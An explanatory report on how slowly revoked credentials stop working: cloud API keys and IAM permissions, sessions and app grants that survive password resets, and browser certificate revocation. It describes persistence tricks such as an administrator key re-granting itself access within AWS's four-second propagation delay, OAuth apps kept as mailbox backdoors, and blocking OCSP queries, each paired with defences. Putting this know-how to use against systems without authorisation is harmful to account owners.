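How much a holder can do in the window depends on the holder's speed as well as the window's length. At four requests a second and a success rate of 49%, about 1,900 requests succeed in a 16-minute window. At 400 a second, about 190,000 do, provided no other limit stops them. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), a theoretical paper on delayed revocation, centers on the distinction between limiting how long a server may act on outdated permissions and limiting the number of operations. The damage grows with the holder's speed under a time limit, but not under an operation limit. If a key needed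 a fresh check after every 100 uses, a fast thief would get no more out of it than a slow one. However, many servers would have to keep a common count, which requires some of the quick communication that eventual consistency avoids.

*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes an open standard under which every leaked credential would be "dead, or dying, within sixty seconds of being found". Google service account keys stop working about 5 seconds after deletion, which would leave 55 seconds to decide on and issue the revocation. The newer Gemini keys take about a minute, which would leave no time for those steps. Standard Google API keys kept working for nearly eight minutes even in Aikido's fastest trial, so they would miss the target unless "dying" covers a key whose deletion is still spreading.

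### Four seconds on Amazon's cloud

AWS revokes keys far faster than that. *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*, by Agavriloae, who heads research at the security company OFFENSAI, puts the delay at about 4 seconds. Agavriloae showed that this delay matters a great deal when the credential carries administrative rights, meaning permission to change permissions. It would hardly matter for most stolen credentials, since a thief who has had a key for a week gains little from a few more seconds.

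An AWS account's records show a change at once, but the servers that check requests take about 4 seconds to act on it. A key holder who is watching the records can therefore see a withdrawal while they still have the rights needed to reverse it.

Suppose a club keeps its membership list in an office and sends copies to the guards at each door. The secretary crosses out a name, and the new copies will take a few minutes to arrive. If the person crossed out is in the office and allowed to edit the list, they can write their name back in, and the guards never receive a list without it. The fourth of the five steps of a withdrawal has then started but never finishes, however short the delay was meant to be. A program can react within 4 seconds, which a person could rarely do.

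After the disclosure, AWS blocked the use of a deleted access key to create a new one. When Agavriloae wrote, the other routes were still open, including changes to permission policies, roles and group membership. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* found that, despite this fix, someone with an administrator's key could still use it to get a new credential indirectly in the seconds after the owner disabled it.

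### A ban the holder cannot edit

Sonrai's researcher acted as the defender against a testing tool from OFFENSAI that held administrator credentials and reacted automatically. The researcher tried nearly a dozen ways of removing the tool's access, including taking away permissions, adding bans, disabling the key and deleting the account. None of the standard measures that AWS recommends worked. Very fast scripted responses sometimes worked by interrupting the tool partway through, but the researcher cautions that they exploited this tool's particular behavior and might fail against another.

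A ban set one level higher, at the organisation, stayed in force. AWS lets a company group its accounts into an organisation and set rules for all of them. Someone with full control of one member account can't edit those rules, so they can't reverse the ban. Agavriloae recommends imposing the organisation-level ban first, then deleting keys and ending sessions in the usual way.

This protection isn't available to a standalone account, which doesn't belong to an organisation and so has no higher level. The rules also don't apply to the management account, from which the organisation is run. An intruder who has taken over that account is already at the top level, and Sonrai Security remarks that the company then has far bigger problems than a delay of a few seconds. Even where the rules do apply, a ban that names one identity doesn't block a second one that the holder created earlier, so somebody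 still has to look for those.

Agavriloae describes the higher-level ban as immediate, but neither Agavriloae nor Sonrai gives measurements of it. It might well take some seconds to spread too. Its advantage is that the holder can't remove it, so it will eventually take effect even if it spreads slowly, whereas a ban that the holder can remove may never take effect.

The Sonrai test is not independent evidence of the original finding, because its researcher had worked with the tool's maker and helped make the tool harder to stop. Sonrai's report that its own commercial product succeeded adds little, since the product relies on the same organisation-level rules. The result also describes an extreme case, in which the holder has full administrative rights and an automated response ready in advance. Someone with a key that can only read files gets 4 more seconds of reading and can't undo anything.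 Still, the logic is hard to fault, and it would apply to any system in which the holder can edit the record that is supposed to exclude them.

### The other large clouds

*Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers*, a blog post from early 2026, extends the question to Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and Alibaba Cloud. It reports a delay of 4 to 14 seconds for each provider, but the tester timed different events, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

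| Provider | What the tester did | What the figure measures | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Added a ban to a user | The earlier OFFENSAI result; in the tester's own run the user removed the ban after 3 seconds | about 4 seconds |
| Google Cloud | Disabled a service account | Time until the account had re-enabled itself | about 5 seconds |
| Alibaba Cloud | Added a ban to a user | Time until the first refusal | about 7 seconds |
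| Azure | Disabled a user | Time until the user's own session showed the account as disabled | about 14 seconds |

In a separate Azure run, the user could keep making requests for about 9 seconds, which is closer to what the Alibaba figure measures. Most of the figures come from single runs, though the tester repeated the Google result. The scripts also checked only about once a second, and according to the post, network delays may have distorted the timings. The results are therefore not reliable enough to rank the four providers. They do support the conclusion that withdrawing an account's permissions takes seconds on all four, and that a holder with administrative rights could reverse the withdrawal on any of them.

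The comparison also helps interpret Google's 23 minutes. The tester disabled accounts and added bans but did not delete any API keys. A Google Cloud customer may see a disabled service account lose access within seconds, while a deleted API key keeps working for a quarter of an hour. Incident planners need to measure the delay for each type of credential and repeat the measurement periodically, since a provider can lengthen or shorten the delay without notice.

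Azure was the only cloud where reversing the withdrawal of access did not restore it immediately. The user managed to re-enable the account, but by then Continuous Access Evaluation had cancelled the old token, and signing in again did not help at first. The account worked as before after a wait, which the tester did not time.

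## Tests of password changes: what stays logged in

Deleting a cloud key removes the credential that servers check, but changing a password often doesn't. If Ines changes her password on Tuesday, an intruder who logged in as her on Monday can't log in again but may not need to, because the Monday session is a separate credential that ends early only if the website cancels it. Her refresh tokens and the scheduling app's grant are also separate from the password.

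Researchers who test password changes have therefore mostly looked at what survives them, and much less at how long the surviving access lasts.

### One reset, several results

Microsoft publishes fairly detailed rules for Entra ID on what stays logged in after a password change. The rules differ depending on whether the login used the password or something else, such as a fingerprint or a PIN. Separate rules cover apps that use their own secret to identify themselves when they request new tokens. The table below summarizes the rules as of July 2025.

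| Event | Logins made with the password | Browser sessions opened without it | Refresh tokens obtained without it | Apps with their own secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The password expires | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| The user changes or resets it, or an administrator resets it in the Azure portal | End | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| An administrator resets it in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin center | End | Continue | End | End |
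| The user or an administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens | End | End | End | End |

How much access an administrator cuts off by resetting Ines's password thus depends on which of Microsoft's web pages they use, and probably few administrators know this. No kind of password reset ends a browser session that somebody opened without the password. Explicitly revoking the refresh tokens does end such a session. Microsoft's "single sign-out" does too, but it doesn't revoke the refresh tokens.

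Leaving non-password logins active after a password change makes some sense, because a leaked password doesn't make a fingerprint login any more suspect. But this reasoning fails if the intruder copied a session or added their own login method, and the person resetting the password often doesn't know how the intruder got in.

When Entra ID replaces a refresh token with a new one, it doesn't cancel the old one, so an intruder's copy can keep working after Ines's program has switched to the new token. Microsoft tells developers to delete the old token securely.

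ERNW timed how quickly a password reset and other events take effect at the Microsoft services that receive them through Continuous Access Evaluation. SharePoint and Teams mostly began refusing the old access token within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange Online often took up to five minutes, even after a password reset. Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach most Microsoft 365 data, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. ERNW measured each combination only three times and sent a request every ten seconds, so the figures are rough, but they are far below the 60 to 90 minutes an ordinary access token can last.

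### What popular websites announce

Few websites publish rules as detailed as Microsoft's, so researchers have to create accounts and test them. For *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update*, Krause, Suray and colleagues (2026) created accounts on 111 of the most visited websites between September 2024 and February 2025. Two researchers separately went through 96 processes for changing a password, which start from a logged-in account, and 109 for resetting one, which start from a "Forgot password?" link.

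The researchers recorded a logout of all devices after 8 of the 96 password changes and 7 of the 109 resets. They recorded a partial logout, which spares the session used to set the new password, after another 12 changes and 4 resets. A partial logout may be just as good for getting rid of an intruder. Counting both kinds, about 21% of changes and 10% of resets logged out at least some other sessions.

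Krause and colleagues discuss the 8 and the 7 as the sites that ended all sessions, but under their protocol they recorded whether the website *communicated* that all sessions expire. The procedure they describe doesn't include checking whether a second browser, logged in beforehand, has lost access. If a site cancelled every other session without saying so, they would have recorded it as not ending them.

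Another 21 of the 96 sites logged the researchers out after the change without warning. Some of these sites may have cancelled every session and others only the one in use. If none of these groups overlap, the other 55 sites announced nothing and kept the researchers logged in, and the data don't show what happened to other sessions there. The 8% figure that people are likely to quote from this study measures only what sites announced.

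Krause and colleagues consider a session that stays logged in less serious after a password reset than after a password change, because a reset invalidates the credentials used before. This reasoning is not very convincing, because a change also invalidates the old password, and an old session can stay logged in after either.

Someone who shared a password with a former partner will want changing it to log out every device, but someone who changes it as a routine precaution may not want to log in again on a phone, a tablet and a television. Krause and colleagues therefore recommend that every password form list the other sessions, tokens and cookies and offer to end them.

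An intruder with a live session may also be able to change the password before the owner does. Of the 96 sites, 16 did not ask for the current password before accepting a new one, though some may have checked the user's identity in another way. On 34 sites, the owner received no message that the password had changed.

### Sessions that outlived a reset

Sudhodanan and Paverd (2022) came closer to a direct test in *Pre-hijacked accounts*, although they were studying a different problem. They looked at accounts that an attacker opens with a victim's email address before the victim signs up. When the victim later tries to register, they learn that an account already exists, assume they forgot about it, and reset the password. If any of the attacker's access survives the reset, the attacker and the victim now share the account.

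Between January and June 2021, the researchers tried five versions of this attack on 75 popular services and found at least 35 vulnerable to one or more. In the version most relevant here, the attacker stays logged in. The attacker's session still worked after the owner got in on 19 of the 74 services where this could be tested. On five of the 19, the attack could succeed without a password reset, for instance because the owner could use a one-time login link. The other 14, or 19% of the 74, are fairly clean evidence that a session can keep working after a password reset.

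The other 55 services may not have cancelled old sessions either. A service that requires people to confirm their email address before using an account blocks this attack at the start, however it handles sessions later. So 19% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

This fits only loosely with what Krause and colleagues found. In the 2021 tests, as many as 60 of 74 services (81%) may have ended old sessions on a reset, whereas only 10% of the sites in the later study announced that they would end any. The true share for popular sites is probably well inside that range. Narrowing it would be tedious but not difficult, since a tester needs only to log in from two browsers, reset the password in one and reload the page in the other.

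LinkedIn's password form had an option to end other sessions, but the box was unticked by default, so a user who overlooked it left any intruder logged in. After Sudhodanan and Paverd reported this in June 2021, LinkedIn made ending the sessions the default. WordPress.com also kept old sessions logged in after a password change, but it marked the researchers' reports "Not Applicable".

In the remaining versions, the reset leaves something other than a session in place. On 12 of 49 services, the attacker could get back in through something they had attached to the account earlier, such as a second email address, a phone number or their own account with an identity provider. On 11 of 72, an attacker who had requested a change of the account's email address before the reset could complete it afterwards and then reset the password themselves. On Dropbox, one of the 11, the reset logged the attacker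 out but left the change pending, and the user would have had to notice it in the settings and cancel it. In both cases the website would work as designed for an honest user who had added a second address, which may be why designers overlook the problem.

### Accounts that depend on another login

An intruder is harder to lock out when the stolen account is one that its owner uses to log in elsewhere. In *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou*, Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues (2018) studied 95 services (29 websites and 66 iPhone apps) that let people log in with Facebook. Acting as the intruder, the researchers used a hijacked Facebook account to get into the victim's account at each service, then switched to the victim's role and tried to get the intruder out.

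They tried six remedies separately: logging out of Facebook, logging out of the service, changing the Facebook password, setting or changing a password at the service, withdrawing the service's permission to use the Facebook account, and ending the service's active sessions. Of the 95 services, 85 (89.5%) had no option to end active sessions. At 71 services (74.7%), nothing the victim could do removed the intruder.

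Only seven services logged the user out after a reset of the Facebook password, and that result assumes the victim chose to log out of their other Facebook sessions. Facebook's form made this optional, and the default choice did not affect the intruder.

Some attempts to remove the intruder succeeded only partly. On Goodreads, the victim could force the intruder out of the website by withdrawing the Facebook permission and ending all sessions, but the intruder stayed logged in through the app. A test that checked only the website would have missed this remaining access. On the travel site Kayak, the intruder could still read part of the account whatever the victim did.

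Better options at each service would have given victims only limited help, because they would have had to remember every service they had joined with Facebook login and repeat the remedy at each. Ghasemisharif and colleagues scanned the million most popular websites and found Facebook login on 42,232. Victims would also have had to check services they had never joined, since the intruder could have opened accounts there in their name and waited for them to join.

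Ghasemisharif and colleagues therefore proposed a "single sign-off". The identity provider would keep a list of the services that had accepted a user's login. When the user reported a hijacking, the provider would require them to change their password, then end its own sessions for that user and send each service a signed message. The service would then cancel all the user's sessions and tokens and, if it also used passwords, require a new password. A service that was itself an identity provider would pass the message on.

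A draft standard for logout messages at the time allowed finer choices, such as ending one session and keeping the others. Under the draft, refresh tokens meant for use while the user is away should normally stay valid after a logout. Ghasemisharif and colleagues thought such choices risky because developers would implement them inconsistently and a frightened user might pick the wrong one. Their objection seems right for a hijacking but less so for an ordinary logout at the end of the day, when people expect overnight jobs to keep running.

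### What has changed since 2018

The Shared Signals standards now define messages much like those Ghasemisharif and colleagues wanted, though adoption is patchy. There has been clearer progress in showing account owners what is logged in. In 2018, ten of the 95 services let users view their active sessions, and none alerted them to other devices. Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues (2026), in *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure*, examined 100 popular services between May 2024 and July 2025. They found that 26 listed sessions, 35 listed devices, and 37 sent some kind of security notice. But 29, including Booking.com and Flickr, had no log or notice from which a user could learn that somebody else had been in the account.

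The earlier sample consisted of services with Facebook login, mostly phone apps, while the later one covered only websites. The increase is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the samples differ too much to show a rate of improvement.

A site may also show users their sessions without letting them end them. Markert, Adhikari and Das (2023), in *A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites*, examined 158 websites popular in 30 countries. They report that 33% let users sign out of individual sessions and 27% let them sign out everywhere. Their coders checked whether the sites gave instructions for these steps, but did not test whether the sign-out worked. The Goodreads result shows why such testing matters. The study could also have missed sites that had a sign-out button but no instructions for it.

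Signing out everywhere is safer than ending one session, which requires the owner to tell the intruder's session from their own. The lists of active sessions are unreliable for this. Bhattacharya and colleagues found 61 services that described the device or location behind a login, and 41 of them displayed false details when the researchers disguised the second device. Twitter's list showed three active sessions when there were two. An owner who trusts such a list might log out their own laptop and leave the intruder logged in.

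### An app that kept reading the mail

An app grant can outlast a password change even if the service ends every session. The security company Proofpoint demonstrated this in a Microsoft environment in 2025. In *Beyond credentials*, its researchers used a compromised work account to set up an app inside the organisation with permission to read the user's mail, then changed the user's password, as a security team would. The app kept obtaining new tokens and could read both old messages and new ones as they arrived.

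The app identified itself with a secret that was valid for two years, and Proofpoint warns that access could last until the secret expires or somebody removes the app. That is probably true if nobody intervenes, but the app also needed the refresh token it held for the user's mailbox. According to Microsoft's table, that token stops working if an administrator revokes all of the user's refresh tokens or resets the password in the Entra admin center. Proofpoint doesn't specify how it changed the password, but its result matches the behavior Microsoft documents for users who change their own.

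Proofpoint also describes a real case in which an intruder, probably using a phishing kit that captures login sessions, got into a user's account. The intruder created mailbox rules and registered an internal app named "test" with permission to read the mail. About four days later, the user's password was changed. Proofpoint then saw failed login attempts from a home internet connection in Nigeria, so the new password blocked the intruder's original route, but the app remained active.

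The case shows that intruders set up such apps in real attacks and that the apps can keep their access after a password change. Proofpoint doesn't report that anybody read mail through the app afterwards, and the failed logins may suggest that the intruder preferred to log in with the password. The company sells protection against this kind of attack, but its main finding agrees with Microsoft's documentation. Proofpoint did not release the tool it built for the test, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn trusted OAuth apps into cloud backdoors*.

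Google handles app grants differently. According to Notebookcheck, a technology news site, Google lists six events that end a grant:

- the user withdraws it
- the app doesn't use it for six months
- the user changes the password and the grant involves Gmail
- the account exceeds the permitted number of grants
- a time limit on the grant runs out
- an administrator restricts a service that the app uses

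If Ines's calendar were with Google, her scheduling app would therefore keep its access after a password change, but an app that also read her mail would lose it. This is a reasonable compromise, because mail is the most useful thing for an intruder to read (password resets arrive there) and people would hesitate to change a password if it broke every connected app. However, changing a password then protects files and calendars less than it protects mail.

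Google states that changing or resetting a password signs the user out everywhere except on devices the user confirms logins with, some devices with third-party apps that have access to the account, and home devices that have access, such as smart speakers. The first exception presumably keeps owners from locking themselves out. It helps an intruder only if the intruder has one of those devices, which is a real possibility when the intruder is a family member.

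### What a complete reset has to cover

Both companies recommend doing more than changing the password. Google advises administrators to sign the user out and lists revoking third-party apps' access as an additional step. It also warns that after a phone is wiped, the user can still reach the same data through web apps and other authorised devices. The table below combines the two companies' guidance with the paths that stayed open in the tests.

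| What may still work | What closes it |
|---|---|
| Sessions and refresh tokens | Sign out of all sessions and, in Entra ID, revoke all refresh tokens explicitly |
| Access tokens already issued | Continuous Access Evaluation where the service supports it, otherwise waiting up to 90 minutes in Entra ID |
| App grants | Withdraw each one that the owner doesn't recognise or need |
| Apps registered inside the organisation | Delete their secrets and certificates, then the apps and their permissions |
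| Recovery addresses, phone numbers and linked logins | Remove unfamiliar ones and cancel pending changes |
| Other ways to log in, such as app passwords, PINs or security keys | Delete any that the owner did not set up |
| Keys that the account created | Delete or replace each one |
| Lost or unfamiliar devices | Disable them, and wipe them if they hold data |
| Accounts at services that accept this login | End the sessions at each service |
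| Mailbox rules | Delete any that the owner did not write |

A mailbox rule that forwards or hides messages works without anyone being logged in, though it is not a credential. Some older programs use app passwords because they can't handle a second login step. According to an older Microsoft support page, an app password may seem to work for 8 to 24 hours after it is deleted, because the program is still using a token it obtained earlier.

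If Ines ends all sessions before changing the password, an intruder who knows the password can log straight back in. If she changes the password but leaves the intruder's phone number on the account, the intruder may be able to reset it. She should change the password, then end all sessions, and remove the phone number before she starts on the apps. Afterwards, she should check the sessions, recovery details and apps again in case the intruder added something while she was working.

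Even an administrator can't always complete the list alone. Suppose a client has invited Ines into its Entra directory as a guest to work on shared files. The client can remove her from the directory, but Microsoft notes that her home organisation has to revoke her refresh tokens. If the client is the first to notice that someone has stolen her login, it has to ask her employer to revoke them.

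## Internet-wide measurements: revoked and outdated certificates

Unlike revoking a guest's stolen login, which requires the cooperation of one other organisation, revoking a website's certificate depends on every visitor's browser. The site's owner asks the certificate authority that issued the certificate to revoke it. The authority publishes the revocation, and each browser must then receive it and act on it.

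A browser uses the certificate to confirm that it has reached the real site, which holds the matching private key. If a thief copies the private key of Ines's bank, her browser will accept the thief's imitation of the bank's site until the certificate expires or the browser learns that it has been revoked. The thief also has to direct her traffic to the imitation, for instance by running the wireless network in a café.

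Researchers can study certificates across the whole internet because servers present them to anyone who connects, and authorities publish their revocations. A scan tries every address, collects the certificates and compares them with the published revocations. It shows which certificates are still valid and which servers still present them. It can't show harm, because a thief would present a stolen certificate only to victims. It also can't show whether each visitor's browser accepted a certificate, so researchers have to test browsers separately.

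### How a browser learns of a revocation

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), which Rivest hoped to eliminate. A browser finds the list's address in the certificate and may keep its copy until the date by which the authority promises a new one. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, shows a list from Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority. The list names 1,562 certificates and is valid for nine days, so a browser that kept a copy could miss a new revocation for that long.

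A live OCSP query about a single certificate avoids downloading a long list, but the connection has to wait for the answer, typically for a tenth of a second according to *CRLite*, a 2025 article by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The query also reveals to the certificate authority which site the user is visiting. The answer may be out of date, because software may reuse it until it expires. One answer that APNIC reproduces was valid for seven days.

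A server can also fetch the authority's signed answer itself and attach it to the connection, which engineers call stapling. The visitor's browser then doesn't have to contact the authority, so there is no extra delay and no loss of privacy.

Finally, the browser's maker can collect revocations from the authorities and push them to all its users in advance. The browser then looks up each certificate in its own copy. The lists known to Mozilla total about 300 MB, so a browser maker has to either select some of the revocations or compress them.

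### Why blocking the query defeats it

Most browsers that send live queries fail open. By default, Firefox waits two seconds before doing so, or ten for certificates whose owners went through stricter identity checks, according to Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*.

The thief in the café controls the network, so they can send Ines to the fake bank site and block her browser's query to the certificate authority. These queries are easy to spot because browsers usually send them unencrypted. Without an answer, the browser loads the page anyway, two seconds late, and nothing else looks wrong. Mozilla repeats an old comparison of this kind of check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because it fails when someone is attacking the connection.

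The check can still help against some attackers. A thief who diverts the bank's traffic by tampering with its domain records may not control the route between Ines and the certificate authority, in which case her query would get through. But attackers on the victim's own network are among those most likely to be able to use a stolen certificate, and they can also block the query.

Attaching the status to the connection doesn't help by itself, because the thief's server can leave it out and the browser then falls back on the live query. Some certificates therefore carry a "must-staple" instruction for the browser to refuse the connection if a valid status isn't attached. This requires the site's administrators to have set up their servers correctly.

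Browser makers have resisted failing closed for all sites because, when an authority's server is down, a browser that refuses to load the page looks broken next to one that loads it. In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) nevertheless argued for failing closed. They pointed out that authorities can distribute revocation information through many servers, as other popular content is, and thought customer complaints would push unreliable authorities to improve.

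### How owners responded to Heartbleed

In April 2014, Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, gave a large share of the web's administrators a reason to revoke their certificates. It let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, possibly including its private key, without leaving a trace in ordinary logs. Li, Weaver and colleagues estimated that it affected 24–55% of popular sites with encrypted connections. OpenSSL released a corrected version on 7 April, the day the flaw became public. Administrators of affected sites had to install it, get a new certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

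Mutton (2014), in *Certificate revocation*, reported more than 80,000 revocations in the first week after Heartbleed was announced. Judging that response also requires knowing how many certificates needed revoking, which Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, estimated for the million most popular domains. They tested which servers had the flaw, or had recently had it, and found 107,712 certificates whose keys an attacker could have copied. By 30 April, a little over three weeks after the announcement, administrators had replaced 26.7% of these and revoked fewer than 13%.

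Administrators who replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed did not revoke the old one in 60% of cases, so anyone who had copied its key could still impersonate the site. In 4.1% of the replacements, the new certificate used the same key as the old one and so gave no protection against someone who had copied it.

Everyone could learn of the flaw on the same day, so these low figures mostly reflect the process of deciding on and issuing revocations. The authorities' publishing schedules added little delay, since Zhang and colleagues found that 95% of the lists were less than a day old. Revocations also dropped on each of the three weekends after the announcement, which suggests that people were doing the work by hand, though it is unclear from the data whether site administrators or the authorities' staff were off work.

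Some administrators may have judged the risk too small to justify revoking, since a key that an attacker could have copied was not necessarily stolen. Revoking could also cost money. Liu and colleagues mention one authority, StartCom, that issued certificates for free but charged $24.90 to revoke them. Some of the replaced certificates that had not been revoked were valid until 2020, so the exposure could last a long time.

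### What browsers checked in 2015

Liu and colleagues studied revocation from the administrator to the browser. They used 74 scans from between October 2013 and March 2015, which contained about 5 million valid website certificates, and downloaded the certificate authorities' revocation lists every day for six months.

The paper reports that owners had revoked over 8% of all unexpired certificates, mostly because of Heartbleed, up from a little over 1% before the flaw. Its summary describes the 8% as a share of the certificates "served", but the detailed results show that servers were no longer presenting most of them. Among certificates still in use, fewer than 1% were revoked, most of them by administrators who then forgot to replace the certificate on some machine. The larger figure matters more for theft, because a thief can present a revoked certificate long after its owner has stopped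 using it.

The researchers then built 244 test sites with different kinds of revoked or uncheckable certificates and visited them with 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No browser passed every test. Firefox sent live queries but never downloaded a list of revoked certificates. Chrome sent live queries mainly for certificates issued after stricter identity checks. Only Internet Explorer 11 refused a website's certificate outright whenever it could not get the certificate's status.

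None of the mobile browsers tested checked whether certificates had been revoked. On Android, the browsers asked servers to attach a certificate's status, a practice called stapling, but accepted the certificate even when the status was "revoked". Stapling was also rare, with only about 3% of certificates hosted exclusively on servers that supported it.

Chrome also had a pushed list, which it still uses. Over the period of the study, 41,105 of about 11.5 million revocations appeared on it, or less than 0.4%. Of the revocations that Google did include, 60% appeared within a day of the authority publishing them and over 90% within two days. But Google also removed some entries early, a median of 187 days before the certificate expired, so Chrome could accept a revoked certificate again.

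According to Liu and colleagues, administrators saw little point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked whether they had been revoked. Revocations were therefore rare, which gave browser makers little reason to check for them.

### Firefox's compressed list

Firefox has since largely solved the browser's side of this problem on desktop computers. Its system, CRLite, compresses the revocations instead of selecting only some of them. Mozilla switched it on for all desktop users in Firefox 137, which was due on 1 April 2025 according to Feisty Duck's *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking* (2025).

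CRLite relies on Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue. It works roughly as follows:

1. Mozilla collects the certificates in the logs and the authorities' revocation lists, and so knows which logged certificates are revoked.
2. It encodes the revoked ones in a filter, a compact data structure that recognises every revoked certificate but also flags a few good ones by mistake.
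3. It runs the good certificates through the filter to find these mistakes, and adds a second filter that corrects them.
4. Firefox downloads both filters and looks up each certificate on the user's own computer.

The third step is possible only because the logs give Mozilla a nearly complete list of certificates, which it needs to find the mistakes in advance.

For CRLite, Firefox downloads a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and smaller updates every 12 hours, averaging about 300 kB a day. Firefox can then check certificates without querying the authority, so an attacker on the network can't block the checks and the authority doesn't learn which sites people visit. As CRLite came to handle 80% of Firefox's revocation checks, the median time to set up an encrypted connection fell from 56 to 40 milliseconds. Mozilla then turned off live queries for ordinary website certificates in Firefox 142.

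A revocation still takes hours or days to reach users. If a certificate authority updates its revocation list once a day and Firefox fetches new data every 12 hours, the delay could reach a day and a half, plus Mozilla's processing time. That is far longer than the 23 minutes Leon measured for deleted Google keys, but much shorter than the wait for a certificate to expire.

CRLite can also miss revocations altogether. In June 2025, a user noticed that Firefox still accepted a site two days after the authority had revoked its certificate because of a compromised key. Mozilla's *Revoked certificates not added to CRLite* traces this to a bug that had stopped CRLite from reading the lists of one issuer, emSign. The fix added 24 lists that CRLite had never read. Mozilla's logs had recorded the failed downloads, but apparently nobody acted on them until the user complained. A Mozilla developer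 added that a dishonest authority could evade CRLite less visibly by sending Mozilla a different list from the one it sends everyone else. Mozilla's long-term solution is to have outsiders audit the data.

Coverage also depends on the version of Firefox. In May 2025, a user reported in Mozilla's *Implement a CRLite based revocation mechanism* that the Android version, the extended-support version for organisations and the mail program Thunderbird did not use the new data. A new desktop installation had no protection until it downloaded the filters, which it did only when the computer was idle.

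### Chrome, Safari and the end of live queries

Chrome still receives only a partial list of revoked certificates. The Chromium Projects' *CRLSets* explains that this pushed list is mainly for blocking certificates quickly in emergencies, and otherwise contains a subset of the revocations that certificate authorities publish. Google doesn't disclose how it chooses that subset. Chrome makes no live revocation queries unless an organisation's administrator turns them on.

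When Mozilla compared the two systems in August 2025, Chrome's list held about 35,000 of 4 million revocations, or roughly 1%. Mozilla is a competitor, but Google also describes the list as partial. A short list could still be adequate if it held the dangerous cases. Many revocations are routine, such as when an owner closes a site, and missing those does little harm. According to Mozilla's *Chrome uses a curated revocation list*, Firefox developers believe that Google mostly selects certificates whose authorities report a compromised key.

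This approach relies on the stated reasons for revocation, which are unreliable. Mozilla found that about half of all revocations give no reason. Only 1.18% of the revocations that Zhang and colleagues attributed to Heartbleed cited a compromised key, although that was the reason for practically all of them. Authorities may label revocations better now than in 2014, but a browser that selects by label will miss some stolen keys.

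In April 2026, Geoff Huston of APNIC tested whether the main browsers would reject a revoked certificate. He obtained a certificate from Let's Encrypt, revoked it a few hours later and confirmed that it was on the authority's list of revoked certificates. After 48 hours, Firefox, Chrome and Safari all still accepted it. This is expected of Chrome for a routine revocation. Firefox should have refused the certificate, but apparently didn't because Mozilla's CRLite system had fallen behind in reading the public logs that recorded it, and CRLite can't cover certificates it hasn't yet processed.

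The test used only one certificate, and an unusually new one, so it doesn't show how browsers treat a certificate that has been in the logs for months, or one revoked for a stolen key. It does show that "covers all revocations" is true only for certificates that Mozilla has already processed, and that an owner can do everything correctly, see the revocation published, and still have no way to tell when visitors' browsers will act on it.

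Safari is harder to judge because Apple publishes less about its method. As of 2022, Apple's software used a compact list, pushed to devices, to spot certificates that might be revoked. It then checked each match with a live query and accepted the certificate if no answer came. Programs other than browsers are even harder to judge because they may use the operating system's checks, their own or none, and the scans described here don't test them.

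Live queries are disappearing. Industry rules no longer require authorities to answer them. Let's Encrypt reported receiving about 340 billion queries a month at the start of 2025, but its certificates issued since 7 May 2025 no longer contain an address for them. Stapling doesn't work for these certificates either, because it attaches the same signed answers. Software that relied on live queries alone now cannot detect when Let's Encrypt has revoked a certificate.

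Lists have thus become the main way to publish revocations again, and authorities are adjusting them. DigiCert, another large authority, announced in June 2026 that certificates issued from 15 September would point to partial lists of about 9.5 MB at most. That is still a lot to download before a page opens, so most people depend on browser makers to read the lists for them.

### Shorter lifetimes as a backstop

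The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules for certificates, is also reducing the damage from missed revocations by shortening certificate lifetimes. The maximum for a website certificate was 398 days from September 2020, fell to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in 2027 and 47 in 2029. Let's Encrypt, whose certificates have long lasted 90 days, is moving to 45.

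If certificate ages are spread evenly, the average certificate has half its lifetime left, as with access tokens. Without effective revocation, a thief could use a stolen key for an average of 199 days under the old maximum lifetime and about 24 days under the 2029 limit.

APNIC doubts that the reduction in certificate lifetimes will improve security much, because attackers often finish within minutes or hours and a 45-day limit would hardly hinder them more than a 90-day one. This is true of a single quick theft of passwords. Shorter lifetimes help more against an intruder who wants to intercept traffic for months, or when nobody notices that a key has been stolen and requests revocation. They also keep revocation lists shorter, because an authority can drop an entry once the certificate has expired.

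A new certificate helps only if it comes with a new key. Certificates are public, so a thief who holds the old key can copy a renewed certificate that uses it and keep impersonating the site. Zhang and colleagues found that before Heartbleed, up to 53% of replacement certificates reused the old key. If administrators still did that, the thief could continue impersonating the site after every renewal.

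Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last six days. Firefox does not check certificates valid for less than ten days for revocation, because they expire about as quickly as a stored revocation status would. For these certificates, the web has more or less adopted Rivest's 1998 proposal to rely on recently issued certificates instead of searching for revocations.

### Certificates that outlive a domain's ownership

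A certificate can also become outdated without any theft. If a shop lets its domain name lapse and somebody else registers it, the shop loses its authority over the name, but its certificate still identifies it as the holder. Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, measured how often this happens with certificates and two other systems that rely on domain ownership. They call the outdated links "zombies".

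The other two systems are Maven Central and the Ethereum Name Service (ENS). Maven Central is a public library of Java software components. Whoever controls example.com can register the matching name there and publish components under it. ENS connects a domain name to a cryptocurrency wallet. Users can record the link permanently on the Ethereum blockchain ("on-chain") or keep it in the domain's own records, where software looks it up each time ("gasless").

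| System | When it checks who controls the domain | Outdated links |
|---|---|---|
| Website certificates for new domains | At issue, with an expiry date | 2.7% |
| Maven Central | Once | 15.2% |
| ENS, on-chain | Once | About 24% |
| ENS, gasless | At every use | None |

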